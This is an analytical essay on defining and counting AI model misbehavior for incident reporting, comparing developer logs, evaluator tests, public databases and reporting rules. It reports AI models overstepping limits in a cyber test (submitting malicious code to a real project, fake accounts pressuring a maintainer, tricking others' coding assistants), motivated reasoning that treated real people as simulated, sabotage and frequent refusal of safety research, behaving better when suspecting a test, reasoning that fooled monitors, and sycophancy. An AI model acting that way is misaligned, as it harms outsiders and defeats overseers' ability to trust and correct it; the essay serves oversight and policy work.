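Developers and outside testers also count named behaviors, such as deception, sabotage and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored to get a high score). A fixed list makes counting easier but leaves out any behavior not on it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to help, which a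 lab that needed the research done might well count as a failure too.

AISI's later tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also had mixed results. The model refused to help with safety work less often than earlier models, but it continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. Whether it behaved better than its predecessors depends on which of these behaviors matters more.

The evaluation group METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales, deceptiveness and overreach. It defines overreach as how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. A scale avoids a single cut-off, but the word "knowingly" requires someone to decide what the agent knew. The same question arose for AISI after one of its own tests in July 2026.

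### The July 2026 test incident

The test was a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. It had also turned off the filters that normally block malicious activity.

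Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents looked for a solution on the real internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI knows of no resulting harm but still calls the event "a serious incident" (AISI, 2026).

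Both organizations describe the agents' actions as "unsanctioned", which Anthropic defines as going beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, so the standard is what the testers intended. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering. Because of this, a standard based on written rules would not have covered their actions. It would be hard to defend a strict reading under which the agents violated no requirement, since no tester could list every stranger an agent must not attack. Under the same reading, a pump has no defect if its specification doesn't cover leading zeros.

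The size of the incident depends on the unit:

| What someone counts | Total | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | 1 | – |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | – |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 runs with at least one such action | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Known cases of real-world harm | 0 | – |

AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A headline could accurately give either 8 percent or 21 percent. The total of 19 also depends on a broad definition of "unsanctioned". AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says that the actions included "cases that targeted real people and organisations", so others presumably did not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. A definition limited to attacks on people would exclude those messages, although other agents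 found and used them.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed. A week earlier, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff therefore already knew that agents sometimes broke the rules of a test, but AISI said they had not anticipated behavior of this extent and severity.

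### What the model knew

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" and stated that they were simulated. If that was a reasonable mistake, the event is better evidence of a confusing test than of a problem with the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's progress from just before it submitted the malicious code, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

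Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked the model directly, about four additions were enough for most of its answers to describe an attack as harmful and out of scope.

The model often gave poor reasons for considering the maintainer simulated. In 90 percent of its answers to that question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, but such a file is just as likely to be there if the maintainer is a human who uses such an assistant. In 12 percent, it took dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning"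 and suspect that training favored it, but they had no access to the training process.

If a definition of misbehavior requires the model to know that its target is real, whether an attack counts therefore depends on which evidence is used. The model's written reasoning suggests an honest mistake, while its answers to direct questions suggest that it could tell the target was real. The gap between answers and actions also depends on the wording of the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

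Developers who define misbehavior by what the testers intended don't have to determine what the model knew. But the same label then covers both a model that misunderstands its instructions and one that ignores them, and those problems probably need different remedies.

### Thresholds, graders and the resulting rates

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how far each went toward attacking someone outside the exercise. The last stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code:

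| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Counting an earlier step as misbehavior gives different rates from the same transcripts. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver code. Most of its runs reached a length limit, so it might have gone further in longer runs. If looking into an outsider's project counted as misbehavior, every model would have a high rate.

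Both models have zero attempted deliveries in the table, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 stopped mainly because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. A count of near misses would separate the two models. A zero also doesn't prove that the behavior never happens. If the runs were independent, a true rate of 1 percent would still produce no cases in 300 runs about 5 percent of the time.

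In the replication of the July incident, the researchers counted an attack as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. By this definition, ten models continued the attack in 42 percent of 2,250 runs. When a model stopped, it typically left its earlier actions against the maintainer in place. Someone who expects an agent to undo harm it has begun would also count many of those runs as misbehavior.

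Opus 5 classified all the outputs in the study, including its own. Using a single grader makes comparisons between models more consistent, but if Opus 5 tends to accept a certain kind of excuse, that error affects every rate.

It is also unclear how to count a harmful act when the model believes its environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. Järviniemi and colleagues still recorded its attacks, because the attacks were outside the scope of the task whether or not the environment was real. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 had said much the same about real people. But GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is then a poor estimate of what it would do on the real internet.

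The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models suspected more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. The newer models may behave better in general, or only when they recognize this kind of test.

In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. AISI's rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1 percent or less. Anthropic had designed its task so that the only solution was outside the stated scope, and a "severely harmful action" did not have to be an attempt to deliver code. The difference in rates may come from the scenarios, the definitions or both, and neither rate is Opus 5's overall misbehavior rate.

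### How Anthropic reclassified its own incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents from its own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during exercises that should have had no internet connection. The company called them closer to operational failures, since a partner had misconfigured the test environment and the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". In September, after analyzing the transcripts more thoroughly, the company identified those issues as biased reasoning and recklessness.

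The events stayed the same, but the company changed how much weight it gave to the models' own account of them. Anthropic wrote that it should have been more cautious in July, when its view of the models' beliefs rested "solely on what Claude said it believed". If staff had closed the case then, they would have recorded a configuration error. The error was a real cause, and Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but anyone who later searched the records for reckless behavior would have missed them.

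Three models took part in these incidents and seem to have gone wrong in different ways, though a category such as "unauthorized access" would group them together. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry despite strong evidence that the registry was real. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped once it realized its mistake. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

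Anthropic's automated monitors also gave different results for these incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. The cyber filters on Fable 5, a model that Anthropic sells, would have blocked all three incidents, while the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. The monitors that relied most on the model's explanation were new ones that read its reasoning afterwards. They caught two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which concerned Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

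The company's incident count depends on how it searched. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no further case of "similar or worse severity".

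The count of four incidents in 481 million transcripts does not measure how often models misbehaved. A model that deceived its user inside a sealed environment might leave no web address for the first stage to find, and the definition of an incident excludes milder cases. The count also treats four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same target as one incident. Counting each run separately gives a total of seven.

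### What developers publish and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that misbehavior this severe was possible. The company had tested for related behaviors, but never with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviors emerged only after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for wider internal use. A developer that counted only the misbehavior found in pre-release tests would have missed them.

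OpenAI and Anthropic publish different kinds of record. By September 2026, OpenAI had a page with notices on three incidents and nine "misalignment reports", which Järviniemi and colleagues cite. It had also reported that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. That rate covers one named behavior in ordinary work and does not measure how often a harmful action followed. Since the work was presumably real, the models were probably wrong in most of those cases.

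Anthropic's risk reports estimate danger, so a count of events is only part of the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes separate arguments about misalignment the company knows of, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, which could remain true even if the number of incidents rose, as long as each one did little damage. The report also discloses lapses by the company. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several, including training directly on misaligned behavior and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A log of model misbehavior might omit these lapses because people made the mistakes.

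Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR, an outside evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

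The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but could not search transcripts for misbehavior that Anthropic had failed to recognize. The internal version did include examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to consider Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version might therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

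Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that their conclusions did not change during the process. METR obtained better terms for a November review of a different section, on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. With much of the same evidence as Anthropic, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed.

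Comparing developers is even harder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Using the same assessor and period removes two reasons for counts to differ, but each company still controls what it records.

### Two postmortems of released models

Developers also write postmortems when a product used by millions of people has a problem that may be too mild for a risk report. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

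OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but that some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company chose the favorable measurements over these impressions and released the update. None of the tests that decided whether a model was ready for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no sycophancy results to weigh against the favorable ones. It had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal, which may have rewarded agreeable answers.

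The testers' unease would count as an anomaly under the NIST glossary's broad definition, but OpenAI did not treat it as a reason to stop. The company later promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. This widens the definition but also makes it depend more on judgment, and a team under pressure to release could still decide that a vague worry is not serious enough to block it.

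In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in early August, which rose to 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was an error in how some chips selected the next word.

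Users had complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, so it did not treat them as evidence of a fault. Its quality tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred.

"Malfunction" fits the Anthropic faults well, because the servers were not doing what their engineers intended. It fits the GPT-4o update less well, because no server had failed and the model gave the kind of answers its training had rewarded. A user who got bad advice could not have told which kind of problem caused it.

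### Public incident collections

People who want an industry-wide total usually turn to public collections, which depend heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms in which someone implicates an AI system. The public submits reports, and editors decide which ones qualify and which describe the same event. The OECD's monitor, which includes hazards as well as incidents, uses software to search the news, classify articles and group them into events.

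Those rules produce very different totals. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024, while the OECD's monitor can list hundreds of events in a month. The database's editors can read only so many submissions. The OECD's software can process every article it finds, but it may mistake a commentary for an event or split one event into several. A rise in either total could come from more failures, more press interest in AI or, for the OECD, a change in the software.

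Many entries in both collections concern fraud or fake images, which a developer would generally classify as misuse because the model did roughly what a criminal asked. Much of the misbehavior in developers' records, such as cheating on a programming test, harms nobody and never reaches the news. A fall in the number of fraud cases could therefore hide an increase in misbehavior, and a rise could hide a decrease.

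Databases that rely on published reports are also affected by developers' delays in disclosing incidents. The fourth incident that Anthropic found happened in January 2026, but the company disclosed it only in September, after the July events prompted a search. A database that dates events by occurrence would add the case to January's total, months after people may have drawn conclusions from it. Dating events by disclosure would instead make the case part of an autumn increase.

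## Candidate definitions for model misbehavior, applied to the same cases

Developers' records and public databases count such different things that neither can serve as a check on the other. A shared definition of reportable misbehavior would have to come from elsewhere, and the rules for pumps, cars and cloud services suggest five that someone could write down and apply:

1. The harm rule: report an event if a model's conduct contributed to a death, a serious injury or major damage to property.
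2. The recurrence rule: report misbehavior if the chance that it would cause such harm on happening again is more than remote.
3. The trigger rule: report every event on a fixed list, whatever harm it did. A short list might have three entries: a model enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission, copies its own weights to a machine the developer doesn't control, or disables the monitoring of its own work.
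4. The specification rule: report any departure from the document in which the developer describes how the model should behave.
5. The discretion rule: write up the events that the developer's staff think other people can learn from.

### Arguments for and against each rule

The harm rule is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a hospital or a court can often establish that someone got hurt. It also produces few enough reports for a regulator to read them all. But it leaves out precursors, and developers often can't see the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this second problem "detection asymmetry". A developer may see that its model helped someone with a weapon but not what the person did next, while the people who see the damage may not know that a model was involved.

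Voluntary reports could supply the precursors that the harm rule leaves out, but AI developers may file few of them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine US industries and found that legal duties generally cover severe harm, while voluntary programs can fill the gaps. The aviation system ASRS has collected more than two million reports since 1975. A railroad program modeled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete more fiercely over technical secrets than airlines do, so their participation may be closer to that of the railroads.

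The recurrence rule covers many precursors but excludes a model that formats a table badly. Its weakness is that the developer estimates the danger of its own product. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that denied, during NHTSA investigations, that certain problems were related to safety. One later recalled cars for the problems NHTSA had identified.

A regulator can limit this optimism. The FDA, for example, presumes that a malfunction that has seriously injured someone is likely to do so again. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, so a similar rule for AI would have to say whether the next model counts as the same product. If it counted as a different one, earlier injuries would stop counting with each release, even if the new model had learned the same behavior from the same kind of training.

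With the trigger rule, two people who read the same logs should usually agree, even before anyone knows how much damage there was. Gomez and colleagues defend a short list of triggers by citing World Health Organization rules that require a country to report even one case of smallpox. They think an event belongs on such a list when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is probable without action, and nobody can see both the event and its consequences.

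Fixed lists go out of date, though, and companies learn what they leave out. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite research finding that consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a list of technologies from before today's language models would put most current incidents under "other". Lawmakers can schedule reviews of the list and add a catch-all for events that staff judge equally serious, but the catch-all then depends on the kind of judgment the list was meant to avoid.

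The specification rule requires no estimate of harm and covers misbehavior that nobody thought to list, but it would produce too many reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model handles 100 million conversations a day and departs from its specification in one of every thousand. That makes 100,000 reports a day. Analyzing each ASRS report cost about $100, and at that rate, analyzing these would cost $10 million a day.

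Software can sort most of those reports, which makes the rule workable for a company's own log but less so for reports sent to a regulator. Even with sorting, a developer can reduce what it has to report by promising less in the specification, which it writes itself. A device maker can do the same by claiming less on the label.

The discretion rule tends to produce the most informative accounts. In its postmortem on the sycophancy update, OpenAI explained why it had set aside its testers' unease, which an injury report form would not cover. But companies can leave out whatever embarrasses them or would help a plaintiff. Google partly deals with this by letting any stakeholder ask for a postmortem. A regulator could have the same power, and could also choose some minor events at random for a full account.

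### The same five cases under each rule

Three of the cases in the table are real: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the AISI test in which Mythos 5 targeted a software project, and the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The other two are invented. In one, a chatbot tells a user it is safe to double the dose of a painkiller, and the user suffers permanent liver damage. In the other, an agent on an ordinary coding job finds a password in a file and tries to log in to a supplier's server, but a firewall blocks the connection.

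| Case | Harm | Recurrence | Trigger | Specification | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, OpenAI published |
| AISI test incident | No | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Yes, AISI published |
| Sycophancy update | None known | Depends on the unit | No | Yes, if the document rules out flattery | Yes, OpenAI published |
| Painkiller advice | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on what the user said | Uncertain |
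| Blocked login | No | Depends on the firewall | No | Yes | Probably not |

The harm rule and the trigger rule need the least judgment, but each clearly covers only one of the five cases. Because those cases are different, a regulator who wants clear-cut rules would do better to adopt both.

The discretion rule appears to do well partly because of how the cases were selected. The three real cases are well known because someone published an account of them, and the table could not include a case that a company had kept to itself.

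Several other cells are debatable. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, but the maintainer refused it, so as far as anyone knows the model never entered the maintainer's systems. A trigger based on attempted entry would cover both this case and the blocked login, but it might also cover many harmless connection errors. "Leaving the test environment" would be a poor trigger here, since AISI had deliberately left internet access on. AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so a reporting duty that binds only developers would work only if the tester told the developer.

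To apply the recurrence rule, someone has to decide what would count as a recurrence. OpenAI had switched off its safety filters before the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The company may call the danger remote if it considers the same model in ordinary use, with the filters on. But in another similar test, the next victim could be a hospital. It seems better to judge the danger by similar tests, because developers will keep running them.

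The sycophancy update depends on whether the event is one answer or the whole update. Suppose that one flattering conversation in ten million leads to a serious injury, and that the update produces 50 million of them before OpenAI withdraws it. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance of serious injury from any one conversation is remote by any standard. For the update as a whole, the expected number of injuries is five, and the chance of at least one is

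1 − e^(−5) ≈ 0.99

A developer that wanted to avoid a report could judge each conversation separately. The decision to release covered the whole update, which is a good reason to judge the update as one event.

In the blocked login case, the firewall stopped the agent much as a clinician might step in before a dangerous malfunction can hurt a patient, and the FDA requires a report when a clinician does that. A developer could object that the firewall is part of the system and worked as designed. That argument is stronger if the company has tested the firewall against agents that try to get around it.

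The painkiller case is clear under the harm rule only if "contributed" is read loosely, since the user might have taken the double dose anyway. Under the specification rule, the result depends on what the user told the model. Advice that is reasonable for most people may injure someone who didn't mention having liver disease, and the model would then have caused harm while following its specification.

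Gomez and colleagues ran a similar exercise with more cases. They developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination and applied them to ten incidents. They rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". One of the alerts involved an AI coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. One of the discarded cases was a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations beforehand, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. The researchers discarded the case because the AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. This is consistent, but a definition based on the model's conduct leaves out serious failures by the company. The researchers graded the cases using criteria they had designed themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors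 might decide differently.

Gomez and colleagues' most useful finding concerns harm that has no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Treating each case as reportable would produce a constant stream of reports, while requiring one severe event may produce none. They propose "tolerance-based monitoring", in which a developer measures the rate continuously and reports when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would suit the sycophancy update better than any of the five rules, but it would still have failed in April 2025 because OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy.

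### How the reform proposals compare

OpenAI's proposed amendments to California's SB 53, from August 2026, come closest to the trigger rule. They would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the amendments define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This covers the Hugging Face break-in and probably the malicious code in AISI's test. It might cover the blocked login, because of the word "could". It doesn't cover the painkiller advice or the flattery. Because the definition requires both conditions, an agent that wiped a hospital's records without exposing them might not qualify either.

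The duty to monitor may matter more than the definition because it would raise d, the term in the reporting formula for the share of events that someone notices. None of the five rules does this by itself. Ford's crash data illustrates what happens without such a duty.

Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would go much further. Their hybrid scheme, which CSET first set out in 2024, combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. In *AI Incidents* (2025), they want mandatory reports to cover near misses as well as harm, including those that someone or something intercepted. One of their examples is a driverless car that runs a stop sign when no other car is there. They leave hazards, meaning unsafe conditions, to voluntary reports. Under this scheme, the break-in, the AISI incident and the blocked login would probably all be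 reportable, because each could have led to harm. The sycophancy update could be either a hazard or a near miss.

This is wider than the recurrence rule because "could have" replaces "likely", and it would require a lot of paperwork. Dixon and Frase want every mandatory report to include the complete set of components, including technical documents on the model and an ethical impact assessment. That is reasonable after a death, but requiring it for a login that a firewall stopped would probably lead engineers to stop calling such events near misses. A three-line first report, with more detail on request, would fit the scheme's purpose better. Their other main recommendation, an independent agency to investigate incidents, would help make up for the detail missing from short first reports.

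*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Singer and colleagues, focuses more on what California does with the information. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and say the triage of incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. They also say the state must make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents. A definition that left out the Hugging Face break-in would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, but either a recurrence rule or a trigger rule could meet it.

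Other proposals would collect reports of flaws without waiting for events. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a reporting system based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the security practice in which someone who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. It cites research showing that outside disclosure greatly speeds up patch releases. Through such a system, a researcher who discovered that a certain phrasing makes a chatbot give dangerous dosage advice could report the flaw before anyone followed the advice.

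The practice may not transfer neatly to AI models. One flaw can affect several companies' models, so someone has to coordinate the companies. Wei and Heim also note that AI safety failures are probabilistic, and that fixing them in the model is harder than fixing an ordinary security hole. If a fix lowers the rate of bad advice from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, it isn't clear whether the flaw is gone or whether the phrasing is now safe to publish.

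*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. This makes it harder for a developer to change the definition later to exclude an awkward event. But if each developer writes its own definition, nobody can add up the reports or compare them.

### The case against wider duties

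OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that rules should concentrate on the highest-consequence risks and not create needless barriers for startups. This is a fair objection to costly duties. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also quotes an executive who suggests that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs, so a stricter law could protect OpenAI's lead. The objection is weaker against a reporting requirement alone, because a short form costs little and SB 53's computing threshold already exempts most startups.

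Some critics think any duty is premature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarizes their worry that the evidence is still too limited and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US government has opposed state AI rules for similar reasons. But a shortage of evidence is a rather odd reason to reject incident reports, which are one of the easier ways to gather it. A duty to report also doesn't require a company to change its product.

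The more serious objections are practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for relying on terms such as "severe risk" and "loss of control" without agreed definitions or ways to measure them. For comparison, it points out that the US still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed its 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), California's expert group warned that it would be difficult to define "adverse events" and to pay enough people to monitor the reports.

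These are good reasons to prefer triggers that an engineer can check in a log over phrases like "materially increased catastrophic risk". They are also reasons to hire reviewers before widening a definition. They don't show that a narrow rule is safer, since SB 53's rule is narrow but contains some of the vaguest wording.

Some evidence suggests that mandatory reports change behavior. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent. However, data breaches differ from model misbehavior, and complaints undercount identity theft because many victims never file one.

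### Layered reporting

Much of the disagreement about how wide a definition should be comes from asking one record to serve engineers, regulators and the public. An organization can instead keep three records, each with its own rule:

| Layer | What goes in | Who decides | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal log | Any departure from the specification or from what an operator expected | Staff and automatic monitors | The developer, and investigators on request |
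| Confidential report | Serious harm, listed triggers, and misbehavior likely to do harm if repeated | A named safety team, with review by the regulator | The regulator or an independent agency |
| Public notice | Serious harm, break-ins with an outside victim, and totals for the layer above | The regulator, under published criteria | Everyone |

All five cases would probably enter the log, though the painkiller advice would only if the user or a doctor told the developer. The Hugging Face break-in and the painkiller injury would escalate to a public notice. The AISI incident would probably stop at the confidential report, as would the sycophancy update if the regulator treated it as a single event. The blocked login would need only a log entry unless the firewall turned out to be easy to bypass.

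The internal log is useful only if it holds the right details for long enough. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what a developer should report from what it should keep for investigators. It recommends that investigators have activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. An agent's written reasoning and browser history may explain an event but are too sensitive to publish.

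In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what to record when someone attacks an agent. Because an agent acts in many steps, they recommend recording the whole path, including the agent's memory reads and writes and the tasks it passed to other agents. They note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. Anthropic's experience supports this concern. It found its January 2026 incident only after the events of July prompted a search, and a company that deleted its logs after six months might no longer have had the relevant records.

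Protection for reporters matters most in cases that could go in either the log or the confidential report, because an employee may disagree with the safety team about them. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and, according to Sidley, exempts their reports from public records requests. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

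Wei and Heim found that a reporting system can seldom be used both to learn from incidents and to punish them, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer information. They describe a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. One workable rule would give a developer immunity for promptly reporting an event that hurt nobody, but not for any actual harm. The employee who raised the event would be protected whether or not anyone was hurt.

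It also matters who runs the system. NASA operates ASRS and has no power over airlines, which helped pilots trust it. NASA runs the railroad program too, so a neutral operator isn't enough without the industry's support. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a confidential national hub for AI incidents, probably under NIST, that would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public. Any such hub would be a tempting target, because attackers could use a database of recent escapes to learn which defenses had failed. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried about leaks and about attacks on the reporting system itself.

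SB 53 already requires the state to omit from public reports anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A state can still publish totals by category within those limits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether official records of specific incidents have appeared since 2024, separately from whether the law requires reports or covers near misses.

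A company could most obviously cheat a layered system by leaving a reportable event in the log instead of reporting it. A regulator could check for this by drawing random log entries and classifying them itself. Suppose a log has 50,000 entries and the company has wrongly held back 100 of them. A sample of 500 would miss all 100 about 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 1,500 would miss them about 5 percent of the time. The regulator therefore doesn't need a large sample, but it would learn very little from a few dozen entries.

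### Keeping counts comparable when the definition changes

Any of these definitions will need revision, and each revision can make new counts incomparable with old ones. The best protection is to record the facts of each event separately from its classification. If an entry records whether the model gained access, who owned the system, what stopped the model and who got hurt, an analyst can apply next year's definition to this year's events. The analyst can't do that if the entry records only "critical safety incident: no".

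Where the new rule is wider, the developer can mark which of the new reports would also have met the old one. Suppose a developer files 40 reports in 2027 under an old rule and 150 in 2028 under a wider one. The total has nearly quadrupled. But if 60 of the 150 also meet the old rule, the comparable change is from 40 to 60:

- The increase on the old definition is 50 percent, and the other 90 reports come from the wider rule.
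- If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the events were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time.
- If the developer's agents did twice as much work in 2028, comparable reports per hour of work fell by 25 percent.

The last step needs a measure of use, such as hours of agent activity, which developers would have to publish with the counts. The method also assumes that people notice and file the old kind of event as they did before. A wider rule can change both habits, so it helps to keep one narrow count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as break-ins that monitoring software detects. Even this count needs a note whenever the monitoring software changes.

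If the new rule is narrower, the developer can apply it to the old records, as a researcher could with NHTSA's older crash reports.

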